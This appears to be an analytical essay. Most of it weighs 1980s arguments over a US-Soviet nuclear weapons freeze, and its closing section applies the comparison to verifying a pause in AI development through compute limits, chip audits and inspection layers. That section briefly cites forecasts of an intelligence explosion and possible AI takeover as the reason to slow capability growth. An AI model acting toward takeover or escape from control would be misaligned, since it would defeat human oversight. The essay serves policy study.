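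In *The freeze—deep or shallow?*, the physicist Harold Lewis said he was neither for nor against the freeze, because he thought it had so little to do with preventing nuclear war. Physics Today nevertheless labelled his article "Con" and paired it with Feiveson and von Hippel's. Lewis conceded that a halt to nuclear tests would probably halt new technology and be stabilising. He proposed defending some of the silos with non-nuclear interceptors, and thought the United States could agree to far fewer weapons once its retaliatory force was safe.

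Silos are easier to defend than cities because only some of the silos need to survive. The Scowcroft Commission agreed, but thought defending them would still be difficult if an attacker could aim many warheads at each one. It also found no missile-defence technology good enough to go beyond development. Lewis's plan might also have required changes to the ABM Treaty. Its advantage over the MX was that it would have protected American missiles without threatening Soviet ones.

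Critics also worried about ageing and safety. Dean said the Minuteman force would eventually have to be replaced because of its age. Feiveson and von Hippel replied that the United States had deployed all its Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles since 1970, and that ageing would be a serious problem only for bombers, and only if a freeze lasted for decades. Barlow argued that newer weapons were less likely to go off by accident because they had more safeguards, including locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. That is a good reason to improve safety devices but not to build new missiles, and the 1983 House resolution allowed safety-related improvements.

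### Air defences and submarine hunting

Critics also objected that the freeze left out air defences and anti-submarine weapons. Dean told the hearings that it was already "problematic" whether a 30-year-old B-52 could get through Soviet air defences. Von Hippel asked whether the United States could not build an air-defence system too. It could have, but that would not have helped American bombers reach their targets.

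Feiveson and von Hippel conceded that this would gradually weaken both countries' bombers. Supporters hoped that crews could compensate with better jamming equipment, which the freeze did not cover. Garwin said he would not worry about air defences for a modest period, such as five years, but limits on them might eventually be necessary. Paul Warnke, the former SALT negotiator, thought Soviet defences could not yet stop significant numbers of the cruise missiles that American bombers were starting to carry. But a freeze would have capped the number of those missiles, and the United States had only 192 in 1982, so his reassurance depended on when the freeze began.

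The objection was weaker for submarines. Warnke said the Trident I missile, with its range of 4,000 nautical miles, put American submarines beyond any threat "outside of science fiction". The Scowcroft Commission was more cautious but also expected missile submarines to remain very hard to find for a long time. Submarines could still get quieter under Forsberg's freeze, since it allowed replacements. Feiveson and von Hippel calculated that missiles carrying about half of each side's submarine-based explosive power, measured in equivalent megatons, could already reach the other side's capital from home waters.

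The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to complain that the freeze did not cover submarine hunting. The United States had large networks of underwater listening devices, better attack submarines and a clear lead in the technology, while Soviet missile submarines were noisier and spent most of their time in port. The Soviet lead in air defence did not exactly offset the American lead in submarine hunting, but each side depended less on the force that the other was best at stopping. Bombers carried 27 percent of American strategic warheads, and submarines carried 32 percent of Soviet ones.

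Warnke would have left limits on both kinds of defence for later strategic arms talks, whereas the House tried to include them in the freeze in 1983. Leaving them out would have been a reasonable risk over five years, but a much larger one over 20, with old bombers facing new air defences.

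## Would a freeze have delayed negotiated reductions?

Some specialists who had defended SALT II opposed the freeze because they expected it to take years to negotiate and, in the meantime, to draw attention away from agreements the two governments could reach sooner. Several of them agreed that a freeze would in principle be good for the United States.

They most wanted SALT II, which the two governments had already signed. It required the Soviet Union to dismantle some launchers, whereas a freeze would cut nothing until later talks. According to the National Academies, these specialists also feared that the campaign would raise unrealistic hopes of an early freeze and weaken public support for more limited treaties.

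### From a slogan to a treaty

Miller wrote in March 1982 that the freeze had a "deceptive simplicity". Unlike a ballot measure, a treaty would have to define a permitted repair, decide which missile tests could continue, and settle what to do about fighters that could carry nuclear bombs, all in language that both governments accepted.

Supporters answered that a complete halt needs fewer definitions than a partial one, and that the SALT II and test-ban negotiators had already agreed on many of them. This is convincing for nuclear explosions, where the rule would be a total ban, but less so for production, where negotiators would have to define each exception that supporters wanted.

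At the Federation of American Scientists hearings in September 1982, the Soviet-born political scientist Dimitri Simes asked Richard Garwin how long a freeze would take, including the talks. Garwin estimated two years, but only for the technical studies, which he wanted American and Soviet organisations to do together. The SALT II negotiations had taken almost seven years. If freeze talks had started after the studies and taken as long, a treaty would have been ready in about 1991.

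That estimate is crude, but it supports the critics' forecast that a freeze would be slow. It gives much less support to the idea that reductions would be quicker, because 1991 is also the year the two countries signed the START treaty.

A freeze treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In October 1983 only 40 senators voted to keep Kennedy's freeze amendment alive. Some of the others may have objected to attaching it to a bill on the national debt, but supporters would still have been a long way from 67.

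The Harvard Crimson's *K-School Drafts Arms Experts To 'Thrash Out' Nuke Policy* quotes Fen Hampson, an organiser of the January 1983 symposium at the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, as saying that campaigners and arms controllers were meeting for the first time to "thrash this thing out". Paul Doty, a member of the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, said the aim was to work out proposals, not to advocate an existing plan. The White House sent two participants.

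Albert Carnesale, another member of the Harvard group, was due to chair a panel and hoped people would better understand "what the main freeze proposals are". Forsberg had published hers almost three years earlier, and voters had approved versions of it on 25 ballots two months before. If a leading specialist still thought the proposals needed clarifying, the campaign had probably not defined them well enough, and the specialists had probably been slow to study them.

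Carl Duckett, a former CIA official, said at the end of the 1982 hearings that he had arrived biased against the freeze, thinking it too simplistic. After two days, he believed that some of the ideas under that name had great merit.

The campaign itself later tried to avoid the long negotiation. In December 1983 its national conference decided to ask Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Talks on a comprehensive freeze would follow. Congress can pass a funding ban much faster than two rival governments can draft a treaty, and this one covered mainly activities that satellites and seismometers could monitor.

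The campaign lost some of its supporters in Congress over the new plan. The general freeze resolution had been easy to support because it was vague, though the vagueness also made a freeze hard to negotiate. Members had been able to vote for the resolution and then for the MX missile, but they could not vote for both the MX and a ban on money for new missiles.

### What the alternatives would have done

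The proposals that competed with the freeze would have accomplished quite different things. The table's START figures come from Wrenn's *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)* (1982), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would cut | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's freeze | New warheads, missiles and bombers; nuclear and missile tests | Nothing until later talks | Repairs, like-for-like replacement, new submarines with existing missiles |
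| SALT II | Growth above 2,250 launchers; a second new type of ICBM | Roughly 250 Soviet launchers | Nearly all the weapons the Reagan administration planned for the next few years |
| Von Hippel's package | Nuclear tests; production of weapons material; growth above SALT II limits | The same launchers as SALT II | New missiles within SALT II limits; warheads made from recycled material |
| The Harvard group's partial freeze | Growth in the number of strategic warheads | Nothing until later talks | Replacing old warheads with new ones; new NATO missiles |
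| Build-down | Nothing outright | Two old warheads for each new one | Any new weapon, at that price |
| Reagan's START proposal, 1982 | Growth above the new ceilings | 2,452 American and 2,400 Soviet missile warheads | MX, Trident II, new bombers, cruise missiles |
| Soviet START offer, 1982 | Possibly long-range cruise missiles | About 26 percent of Soviet launchers and 7 percent of American ones | Missiles with many warheads |

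SALT II had the great advantage of already being written. But Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" during his campaign, and Haig told the Senate in May 1982 that the administration considered it dead. Parts of it had already expired, and the rest would expire in 1985. It could be ratified only if Reagan changed his mind or another president replaced him.

Ratifying SALT II would also have had modest benefits. Both countries were already observing most of its limits, and Wrenn noted that the administration conceded that its own weapons programme would not conflict with the treaty in the near term. That made the treaty easy to accept, but ratification would have stopped few of the weapons that worried freeze supporters. The treaty's defenders replied that equal ceilings would give later negotiators something to lower, which is a fair point and roughly what happened in START.

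It is hard to blame the freeze for displacing SALT II, because Reagan had rejected the treaty before most Americans had heard of the freeze, and the House freeze resolution of 1982 called for the treaty's prompt approval. But the two causes competed for some support. The historian Henry Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, declined to endorse California's freeze measure because it wanted SALT II ratified first.

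Frank von Hippel tried to avoid this choice with a package that combined SALT II with a nuclear test ban and a cutoff in the production of weapons material. Paul Warnke, the former SALT negotiator, thought the test ban was close. He told the 1982 hearings that talks under Carter had begun with three major obstacles, and that the Soviet Union had given in on all three by the end of 1977. He thought the governments could have overcome the remaining obstacles, and that the real problem was a lack of enthusiasm for arms control.

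The cutoff was much less ready. The United States had last proposed one early in the Nixon administration. Carter's officials could not agree to revive it, partly because the country would need material for thousands of cruise missile warheads, and they never got to discussing verification. Garwin thought the whole package could be ready in a couple of months given the political will, and he pointed out that several presidents had judged such agreements to be in the national interest. The administration's opposition was a bigger obstacle to this part of the freeze than drafting.

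The Wilson Quarterly reported that the Harvard group favoured something even simpler, a freeze on the number of strategic warheads on each side, and considered anti-satellite weapons and cruise missiles good candidates for further limits. The group opposed the B-1 bomber and split over the MX, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nukes Without Illusions*. Its partial freeze would have avoided most of the problems of monitoring factories. But each side could still have made the other's silos more vulnerable by replacing old warheads with more accurate ones.

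### Reagan's deep cuts

Reagan announced his START proposal on 9 May 1982. In the first phase, each side would reduce to 850 long-range missiles carrying 5,000 warheads, with no more than half of the warheads on ICBMs. In the second, the two sides would move to equal throw-weight, which would require the Soviet Union to give up about 7 million of its 11 million pounds and the United States to give up nothing.

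In the first phase, the two sides would have given up almost the same number of warheads, but of very different types. The Soviet Union, which had about 5,500 warheads on ICBMs and 1,900 on submarines, would have had to remove 3,000 from its ICBMs but could then have added 600 to its submarines. The United States, which had 2,152 on ICBMs, could have added about 350 more if it cut its submarine warheads further. The administration justified this difference by saying that ICBMs were the most dangerous weapons and that the Soviet Union had more of them. Critics answered that no Soviet government would dismantle the best part of its force while the United States replaced older weapons it would soon have retired anyway.

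Some of the objections to the freeze also applied to START. It would count missiles, warheads and throw-weight, which are harder to monitor than the launchers counted under SALT. The administration announced the proposal without any provisions for verification. According to the National Academies, the administration still had not agreed internally on those provisions when the talks went into their last recess, even though START would have been easier to verify than a freeze.

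START would not have solved the silo problem either. The Soviet Union had about four warheads for each American silo. The proposed limits would reduce both, but the number of silos could fall faster, leaving six or even twelve warheads per silo. The Harvard group similarly worried that if the United States halved its weapons, an attacker might need to find and destroy fewer than ten submarines for a surprise attack to succeed. A large reduction could therefore leave a country's forces more vulnerable than a freeze would.

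### Two old warheads for one new one

With the build-down, moderate senators tried to get reductions without giving up modernisation. In January 1983 Senator William Cohen proposed that each country eliminate two older, less stabilising weapons for every new one it added. A secret paper in State Department records explains why officials disliked the idea.

By the most generous count under SALT II's rules, the United States had 2,273 missile launchers and bombers. Adding 830 new ones would have required it to scrap 1,660 old ones, leaving 613 old and 830 new, or 1,443 in total. The Soviet Union had about 2,400 and had already modernised them, so it could have added nothing and kept them all. The administration also objected to the freeze on the ground that the Soviet Union had modernised first.

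The senators dealt with this by adding ceilings. Their later plan included a steadily falling limit on the total destructive capacity of each arsenal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators seek attrition in old nuclear warheads* (1983). The Soviet Union would therefore have had to make cuts even if it built nothing new, but the ceilings made a simple rule nearly as complicated as SALT.

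William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)* that the United States might have trouble detecting upgrades to existing Soviet ICBMs, such as better accuracy in the SS-18. If it could not detect an upgrade, it could not demand that the Soviet Union retire anything in exchange. Freeze supporters had the same difficulty with missile maintenance.

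The build-down was easier to support in Washington than the freeze. After the Senate rejected Kennedy's amendment in October 1983, it voted 84 to 13 against killing a build-down amendment. Its sponsors had agreed to withdraw it, so the Senate did not vote directly on the policy. By then Reagan had added a more detailed version to the American position at START. The talks broke off at the end of that year without an agreement.

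### Did the United States need to keep building?

In March 1983 Reagan told a convention of evangelical Christians that a freeze would remove any incentive for the Soviet Union to negotiate seriously, according to Maar. Time had written in May 1982 that START gave the Soviet government a choice between accepting cuts in the missiles that threatened American silos and facing a large number of new American weapons. The administration thought this threat would work because another arms race would be especially expensive for the Soviet Union, whose economy was already under strain. A freeze would remove the threat before the talks had produced anything.

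Officials also complained that the freeze resolutions weakened their negotiating position. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, the officials argued that Soviet leaders would learn what Congress was likely to accept and might appeal to the American public during the talks, while nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government. This concern was reasonable. Wrenn noted that Soviet leaders might prefer to wait and see whether the protests softened the American position.

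A weaker complaint was that the freeze would complicate negotiations by combining the strategic talks with those on intermediate-range missiles. Some of the administration's own spokesmen had suggested merging the two.

Warnke told the 1982 hearings that his experience as a negotiator did not support the claim that the Soviet Union would bargain only if the United States was building weapons. He cited Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of SALT I, who believed that a country gets its leverage from the weapons it could build, and has less to bargain with once it has built them because it has already carried out its threat. Warnke thought this was especially true of cruise missiles launched from land or sea.

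Robert Dean, the State Department official at the same hearings, unintentionally helped Warnke's case. Von Hippel asked him whether the United States would give up the MX, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile if the Soviet Union accepted its START terms. Dean said that the president regarded everything as negotiable, but that there was "an objective need" to modernise and that keeping land-based missiles meant deploying the MX. A Soviet negotiator could reasonably conclude that the United States would deploy the MX whatever he offered, in which case the prospect of the missile gave him no incentive to make concessions.

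Still, START would have limited how many new missiles the United States could keep, so it offered the Soviet Union something. Warnke's argument also doesn't show that a freeze would have preserved American leverage. In principle, the United States could have threatened to resume building if talks on reductions failed, but that threat would have been less convincing after several years in which assembly lines had closed and Congress had spent the money on other things.

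Miller accepted that the Soviet Union might negotiate only to stop American rearmament, but he listed other possible reasons, including the cost of its forces, its reputation in Western Europe and the fear of nuclear war. He noted that a mutual freeze would also take away Soviet leverage, since the Soviet Union was producing weapons too. He added that Reagan's approach could require years of building before the United States had the strength Reagan wanted. Both sides would then be cutting larger and more expensive arsenals.

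Warnke thought the superpowers had to stop building up their arsenals before they could reduce them, but neither the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles nor the START treaty required a freeze first. A country can keep building weapons until it signs an agreement to reduce them, and under a build-down it can keep building afterwards. Warnke's argument about bargaining was better. The administration reportedly wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 110 SS-18s and 210 SS-19s, its most powerful ICBMs. He said the United States could not expect to discuss only the Soviet weapons it disliked, and that once it offered to limit its own new weapons, it would be moving towards a freeze.

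The final START treaty contained something from both governments' first offers. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. The limit on missiles and bombers was fairly close to the 1,800 that the Soviet Union had offered in August 1982. Up to 4,900 of the warheads could be on missiles, almost exactly what Reagan had proposed in May 1982. The two governments had therefore proposed much of the eventual treaty by the end of the first summer of talks, but took nine more years to agree on it.

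The American build-up may have helped bring the Soviet Union to those terms. The argument that it provided leverage is stronger for intermediate-range missiles, because the United States gave up the ones it had deployed. Under START it kept both the MX and the Trident II, so neither was a bargaining chip in the usual sense.

### The Soviet freeze proposal

The Soviet government had been offering various freezes since before START began. On 18 May 1982 Brezhnev proposed that both countries freeze their strategic weapons as soon as the talks opened, and limit modernisation as much as possible. That August, Soviet negotiators offered to reduce to 1,800 missiles and bombers without explicitly making the freeze a condition. They also reportedly acknowledged that the two sides would have to compromise on modernisation. This weakens the claim that a freeze would have displaced reductions, because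 the Soviet Union was willing to discuss both in the same negotiation.

On 4 October 1983 the Soviet Union submitted a proposal for a comprehensive freeze to the United Nations. Nuclear states would stop building up their arsenals, stop all nuclear tests, and stop producing material for weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States could go first as an example to the others. Each side could still replace weapons as part of normal operations and test missiles of types it had already deployed, but not new types.

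Freeze supporters cited Soviet endorsement as evidence that the idea was negotiable. Miller had warned in 1982 that Soviet sympathy might not last through a discussion of details, and the proposal left many details open. It relied on national technical means and the existing SALT compliance commission for verification, with additional cooperative measures "if necessary". Soviet arms-control experts acknowledged at unofficial meetings that dual-capable weapons and non-nuclear defences raised difficult questions. They suggested starting with the widest possible freeze and moving to narrower ones if that failed.

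The proposal got little attention in the United States. A month earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Officials had refused to let Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's plane land in New York, so someone else read his speech. The administration and some critics of the freeze dismissed the proposal as propaganda aimed at antinuclear opinion. On 15 December the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it.

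There was good reason to suspect the Soviet proposal, since it came weeks before NATO was due to deploy new missiles and a freeze would have stopped them. But governments usually propose agreements that suit them, as Reagan had done with START, and a self-interested offer can still be genuine. The United States could easily have tested the offer by asking which factories inspectors could visit. It didn't, so the episode doesn't show whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a verifiable freeze.

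### Did the movement delay the talks or speed them up?

Strategic arms control was in trouble before the freeze campaign became important. *Politics Over Promise* (Miller, 1984) described a decade of failure to place significant limits on offensive nuclear forces. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the Reagan administration's delay in presenting its own proposal had left a void that freeze supporters tried to fill. If so, the objection that the freeze distracted from negotiated reductions has cause and effect largely backwards.

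Wrenn went further, writing in 1982 that the popular movements in Europe and America appeared to have played a significant part in moving the administration from study to negotiation. The dates partly support this. In January 1982 the administration confirmed that it would not set a date for strategic talks, in protest against repression in Poland. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution on 10 March. Reagan presented his START proposal two months later, and talks opened on 29 June, although the situation in Poland was still unresolved.

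But Haig had told the Senate in November 1981, before the freeze became a national issue, that he hoped to begin talks as early as the following spring, and they started only slightly later. The dates alone don't show whether the movement persuaded the administration to drop its condition about Poland or the administration was returning to its original timetable.

Maar found better evidence in the Reagan Library. In April 1982 Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that neutralising the movement completely would be very difficult and proposed working through the media to counter it. By late May the White House had set up a group to oppose the freeze. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt the word "freeze" to win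 over much of the movement.

These memos leave little doubt that officials took the movement seriously, but they are mostly about public relations. They show that the administration wanted to look more committed to arms control, not that it changed what it would accept in Geneva. Maar thinks the movement did force the administration to rethink its positions, and points to Reagan's more conciliatory speeches by 1984. That is plausible, since Reagan was running for re-election, but the speeches are weak evidence that his negotiating terms changed.

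In another, more direct memorandum, Clark told Reagan in 1983 that his decision on the build-down had to take account of both national security and "the actual political situation on the Hill". This is good evidence that domestic politics affected an American position at START. The pressure came from senators who were dissatisfied with both the freeze and Reagan's original proposal, and whose support Reagan wanted for the MX. They were not asking for a freeze, although the freeze probably made their compromise more attractive.

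The MX missile would have struggled to win funding from Congress even without the freeze movement, though the movement may have added votes against it. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 against funding the missile's manufacture, because the administration had not decided where to put it. Lowenthal and Freedman treated this opposition as separate from the freeze. This makes it harder to accept the claim in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) that the movement stimulated the first successful rebellion in Congress against a major weapons programme, when both houses held up money for producing the MX in December 1982.

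Historians still disagree about the freeze movement's effect. Maar lists David Meyer, David Cortright and Lawrence Wittner among those who think it was effective, and J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those who think it was not. Paul Lettow, Martin Anderson and Annelise Anderson give more weight to Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan's beliefs and public pressure could both have mattered, because a president who already disliked nuclear weapons might have been easier to push towards negotiations.

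Wittner has also written that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. That is true of nuclear testing and, soon afterwards, of plutonium production, but not of missiles, which both countries kept modernising throughout the 1980s and after. The campaign had also asked the two governments to stop first and reduce later, which they did not do.

The movement may also have delayed reductions in a way that the SALT supporters did not predict. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that new missile-defence technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. The following March, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. Maar thinks the announcement let him take over the movement's promise of safety from nuclear war.

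The letter does not show why Reagan made his decision, and he had his own reasons for wanting a defence. But the plan became one of the main obstacles to an agreement on strategic weapons, including at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. If the freeze campaign made the plan more attractive to Reagan, the campaign may have helped to delay START after all.

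## Objections to verifying a pause in AI development

Monitors in the 1980s could watch missile tests and large factories but had little chance of finding a small warhead workshop. Anyone verifying an AI pause would have a similar problem. How serious it is depends on what the pause forbids. A pause could ban large training runs, new chips and data centres, research on better training methods, or the release of new models.

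### What an inspector could see

To train a large AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. An inspector can see the data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment from outside, and once inside can count the chips and measure how much electricity they use. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. To find out, the inspector would need the company's logs, and perhaps its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

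A ban on new chips and data centres would be the easiest to check. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and a large data centre takes major construction work. Inspectors would need delivery records and serial numbers but no access to the models, so companies would reveal little. But companies could still train models on the chips they already had, much as a plutonium cutoff would have left the superpowers with their existing stocks.

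A ban on research into better training methods would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors could notice large experiments, which use many chips for a long time, but not small experiments or ideas on a whiteboard. To find those, they would have to read researchers' code and notes, so this ban would expose the most company secrets.

A ban on releasing new models is easy to check for public products, since anyone can try them, and checking reveals almost no secrets. But companies also use new models internally, sometimes for AI research, and only someone with access to their systems would know.

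A data centre is like a plutonium reactor in that both are large, hot and hard to hide. Research and finished software are more like the small components that worried critics of the freeze, except that software is easier to copy. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up six terabytes and fits on one or two hard drives. Someone who copies it has the whole product rather than a single component, though they still need chips to run it.

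Small violations would also matter more under an AI pause than under a nuclear freeze. Freeze supporters could argue that a few hidden warheads were harmless, but a single forbidden training run could produce a model better than any the other side had, and its owner could then run many copies of it.

### Counting training compute

Many proposed limits apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common approximation is

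C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

Companies usually keep N and D secret, and outsiders have not been good at guessing them. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

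Vladimir Nesov, one of those who had guessed too high, revised his estimate the next day in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had put models in the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. Nesov now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter may be closer, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Fairly modest changes to two assumptions cut the total by three-quarters and moved the estimate from well above a limit of 10²⁶ to below it. An intelligence agency would have better information than Nesov, but a limit that outsiders can check only from a model's price and performance is not really verifiable.

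An inspector with access to the data centre could start from the chips instead:

operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 H100s 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. That would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity supplier.

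A treaty would still need counting rules as detailed as SALT II's. According to Nesov, chips usually work about twice as fast when they do less precise arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. The treaty would therefore have to specify which kind of operation counts. It would also have to include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably continue training some models that seemed finished, so negotiators would have to decide whether the extra training is a new run or part of the old one.

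### Six layers of checks

For AI, researchers have at least begun the kind of technical studies that Garwin found missing in 1982. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and the methods are meant to work even against a government determined to cheat.

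The inspectors would have to check that owners were using the chips as they had declared, and that nobody was using chips without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the other's suppliers; older chips may need replacing | Some features are already common, but not for this purpose |
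| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did in total | A cheater might design code or data to fool the checks | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready |
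| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Each side spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings | Already exists |

Inspectors might be able to check a training run without learning how the company did it. The company would declare what it ran, and inspectors would choose parts of this work to repeat on a small, separate set of computers that both sides had secured. Those computers could report whether the results matched without revealing the code. Inspectors would also compare the total declared work with the total implied by power meters. If the chips had done much more than the company declared, the company would have to explain the difference.

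Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they acknowledge that many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested against attack. They expect that a cheater could evade the hardware layers until research advances substantially. The remaining methods are whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which governments could use soon, though it is unclear how well they would work. They also treat verification as separate from the choice of rule. Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than a set number of operations without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

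The six layers of verification may be less independent than they look. A power meter can't measure chips in an undeclared building, so inspectors looking for hidden data centres would probably have to depend on chip sales records, satellites and human sources, and a government could intimidate or mislead all of its people at once.

A secret project is less likely to be exposed by a whistleblower when fewer people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 87 percent with 200 people, but only 18 percent with 20. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems are doing more and more of the work of building their successors. If that continues, a secret project will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will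 become a weaker check.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), arms-control specialists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, raise a more basic doubt in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm, and attempts to read a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper is about military AI, not an AI pause.

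Baker and colleagues' scheme partly answers these objections, because chips, electricity and network traffic are physical. Under a treaty that limits computing power, inspectors do not have to decide whether a model is dangerous. The objections are much more serious for a treaty that bans models above some level of capability.

The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists on nuclear weapons and AI in February 2026. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they thought a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might not suit AI, since private companies lead AI development and the risks are less certain. These differences are good reasons to expect slow negotiations, but they do not show that inspectors would be unable to count chips. The federation suggested starting with smaller confidence-building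 measures.

### Auditing how companies use their chips

A company can keep all its chips running and still slow down AI development if it uses them to serve customers instead of building better models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes that companies limit the share of their computing that goes to "capabilities" research. In the paper, this includes experimenting with training methods, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using any AI systems that help with this work.

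Each company would log every computing job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would sort the jobs into categories, convert chip use into a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In one example, capabilities work takes 66 percent of a company's computing before the change and 20 percent after it. The company would use most of the freed computing to serve customers, which is an advantage over switching chips off.

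On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this delay probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. One of their two suggestions is Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

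Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail. They say the basic version of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. A company might use computers that the audit doesn't cover or describe capabilities work as something else, and this might happen without its executives knowing. With extra measures, Dean and Larsen think auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent.

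Whether that is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6 percent is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 percent could actually be using 21 percent. That is well over the cap but less than a third of its starting share, so the cap would have achieved most of the intended reduction.

The same error would be far too large for a ban on individual training runs. A company with chips equivalent to a million H100s, running at 40 percent of top speed, could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year.

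| Error in the audit | Operations that could go unexplained | Runs of 10²⁶ operations | Runs of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 13 |
| 6 percent | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 8 | 76 |

The same arithmetic applies to unrecorded plutonium, but the result is worse for computing, because a 1 percent error is enough to conceal a whole forbidden training run. However, a company could not simply combine scattered unexplained operations into such a run, because a large run needs many chips working together for weeks. Network taps might reveal that pattern even if the total number of operations did not.

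The auditors would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition but admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect one. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and product work, and to count doubtful cases as capabilities research. This dual-capable problem may be harder with AI than with weapons, because an experiment meant to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

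### Algorithmic progress

The most difficult objection is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. Uranium enrichment plants also become more efficient over time, but a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or uranium. AI has no known minimum of this kind. If researchers find a better training method, they can match last year's models with fewer operations, perhaps few enough to escape notice.

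Kaplan's disclosure strengthened this objection. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource. Some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were among the most capable in the world when Anthropic released them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss quite capable models. He added that reliance on it had already left a serious incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

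The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train and shows what it would take to train an equally good one later if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The chip counts are for H100s running for 90 days.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same model | Chips | Power | What a run of 10²⁶ operations is worth at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 10²⁶ |
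| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.3 megawatts | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

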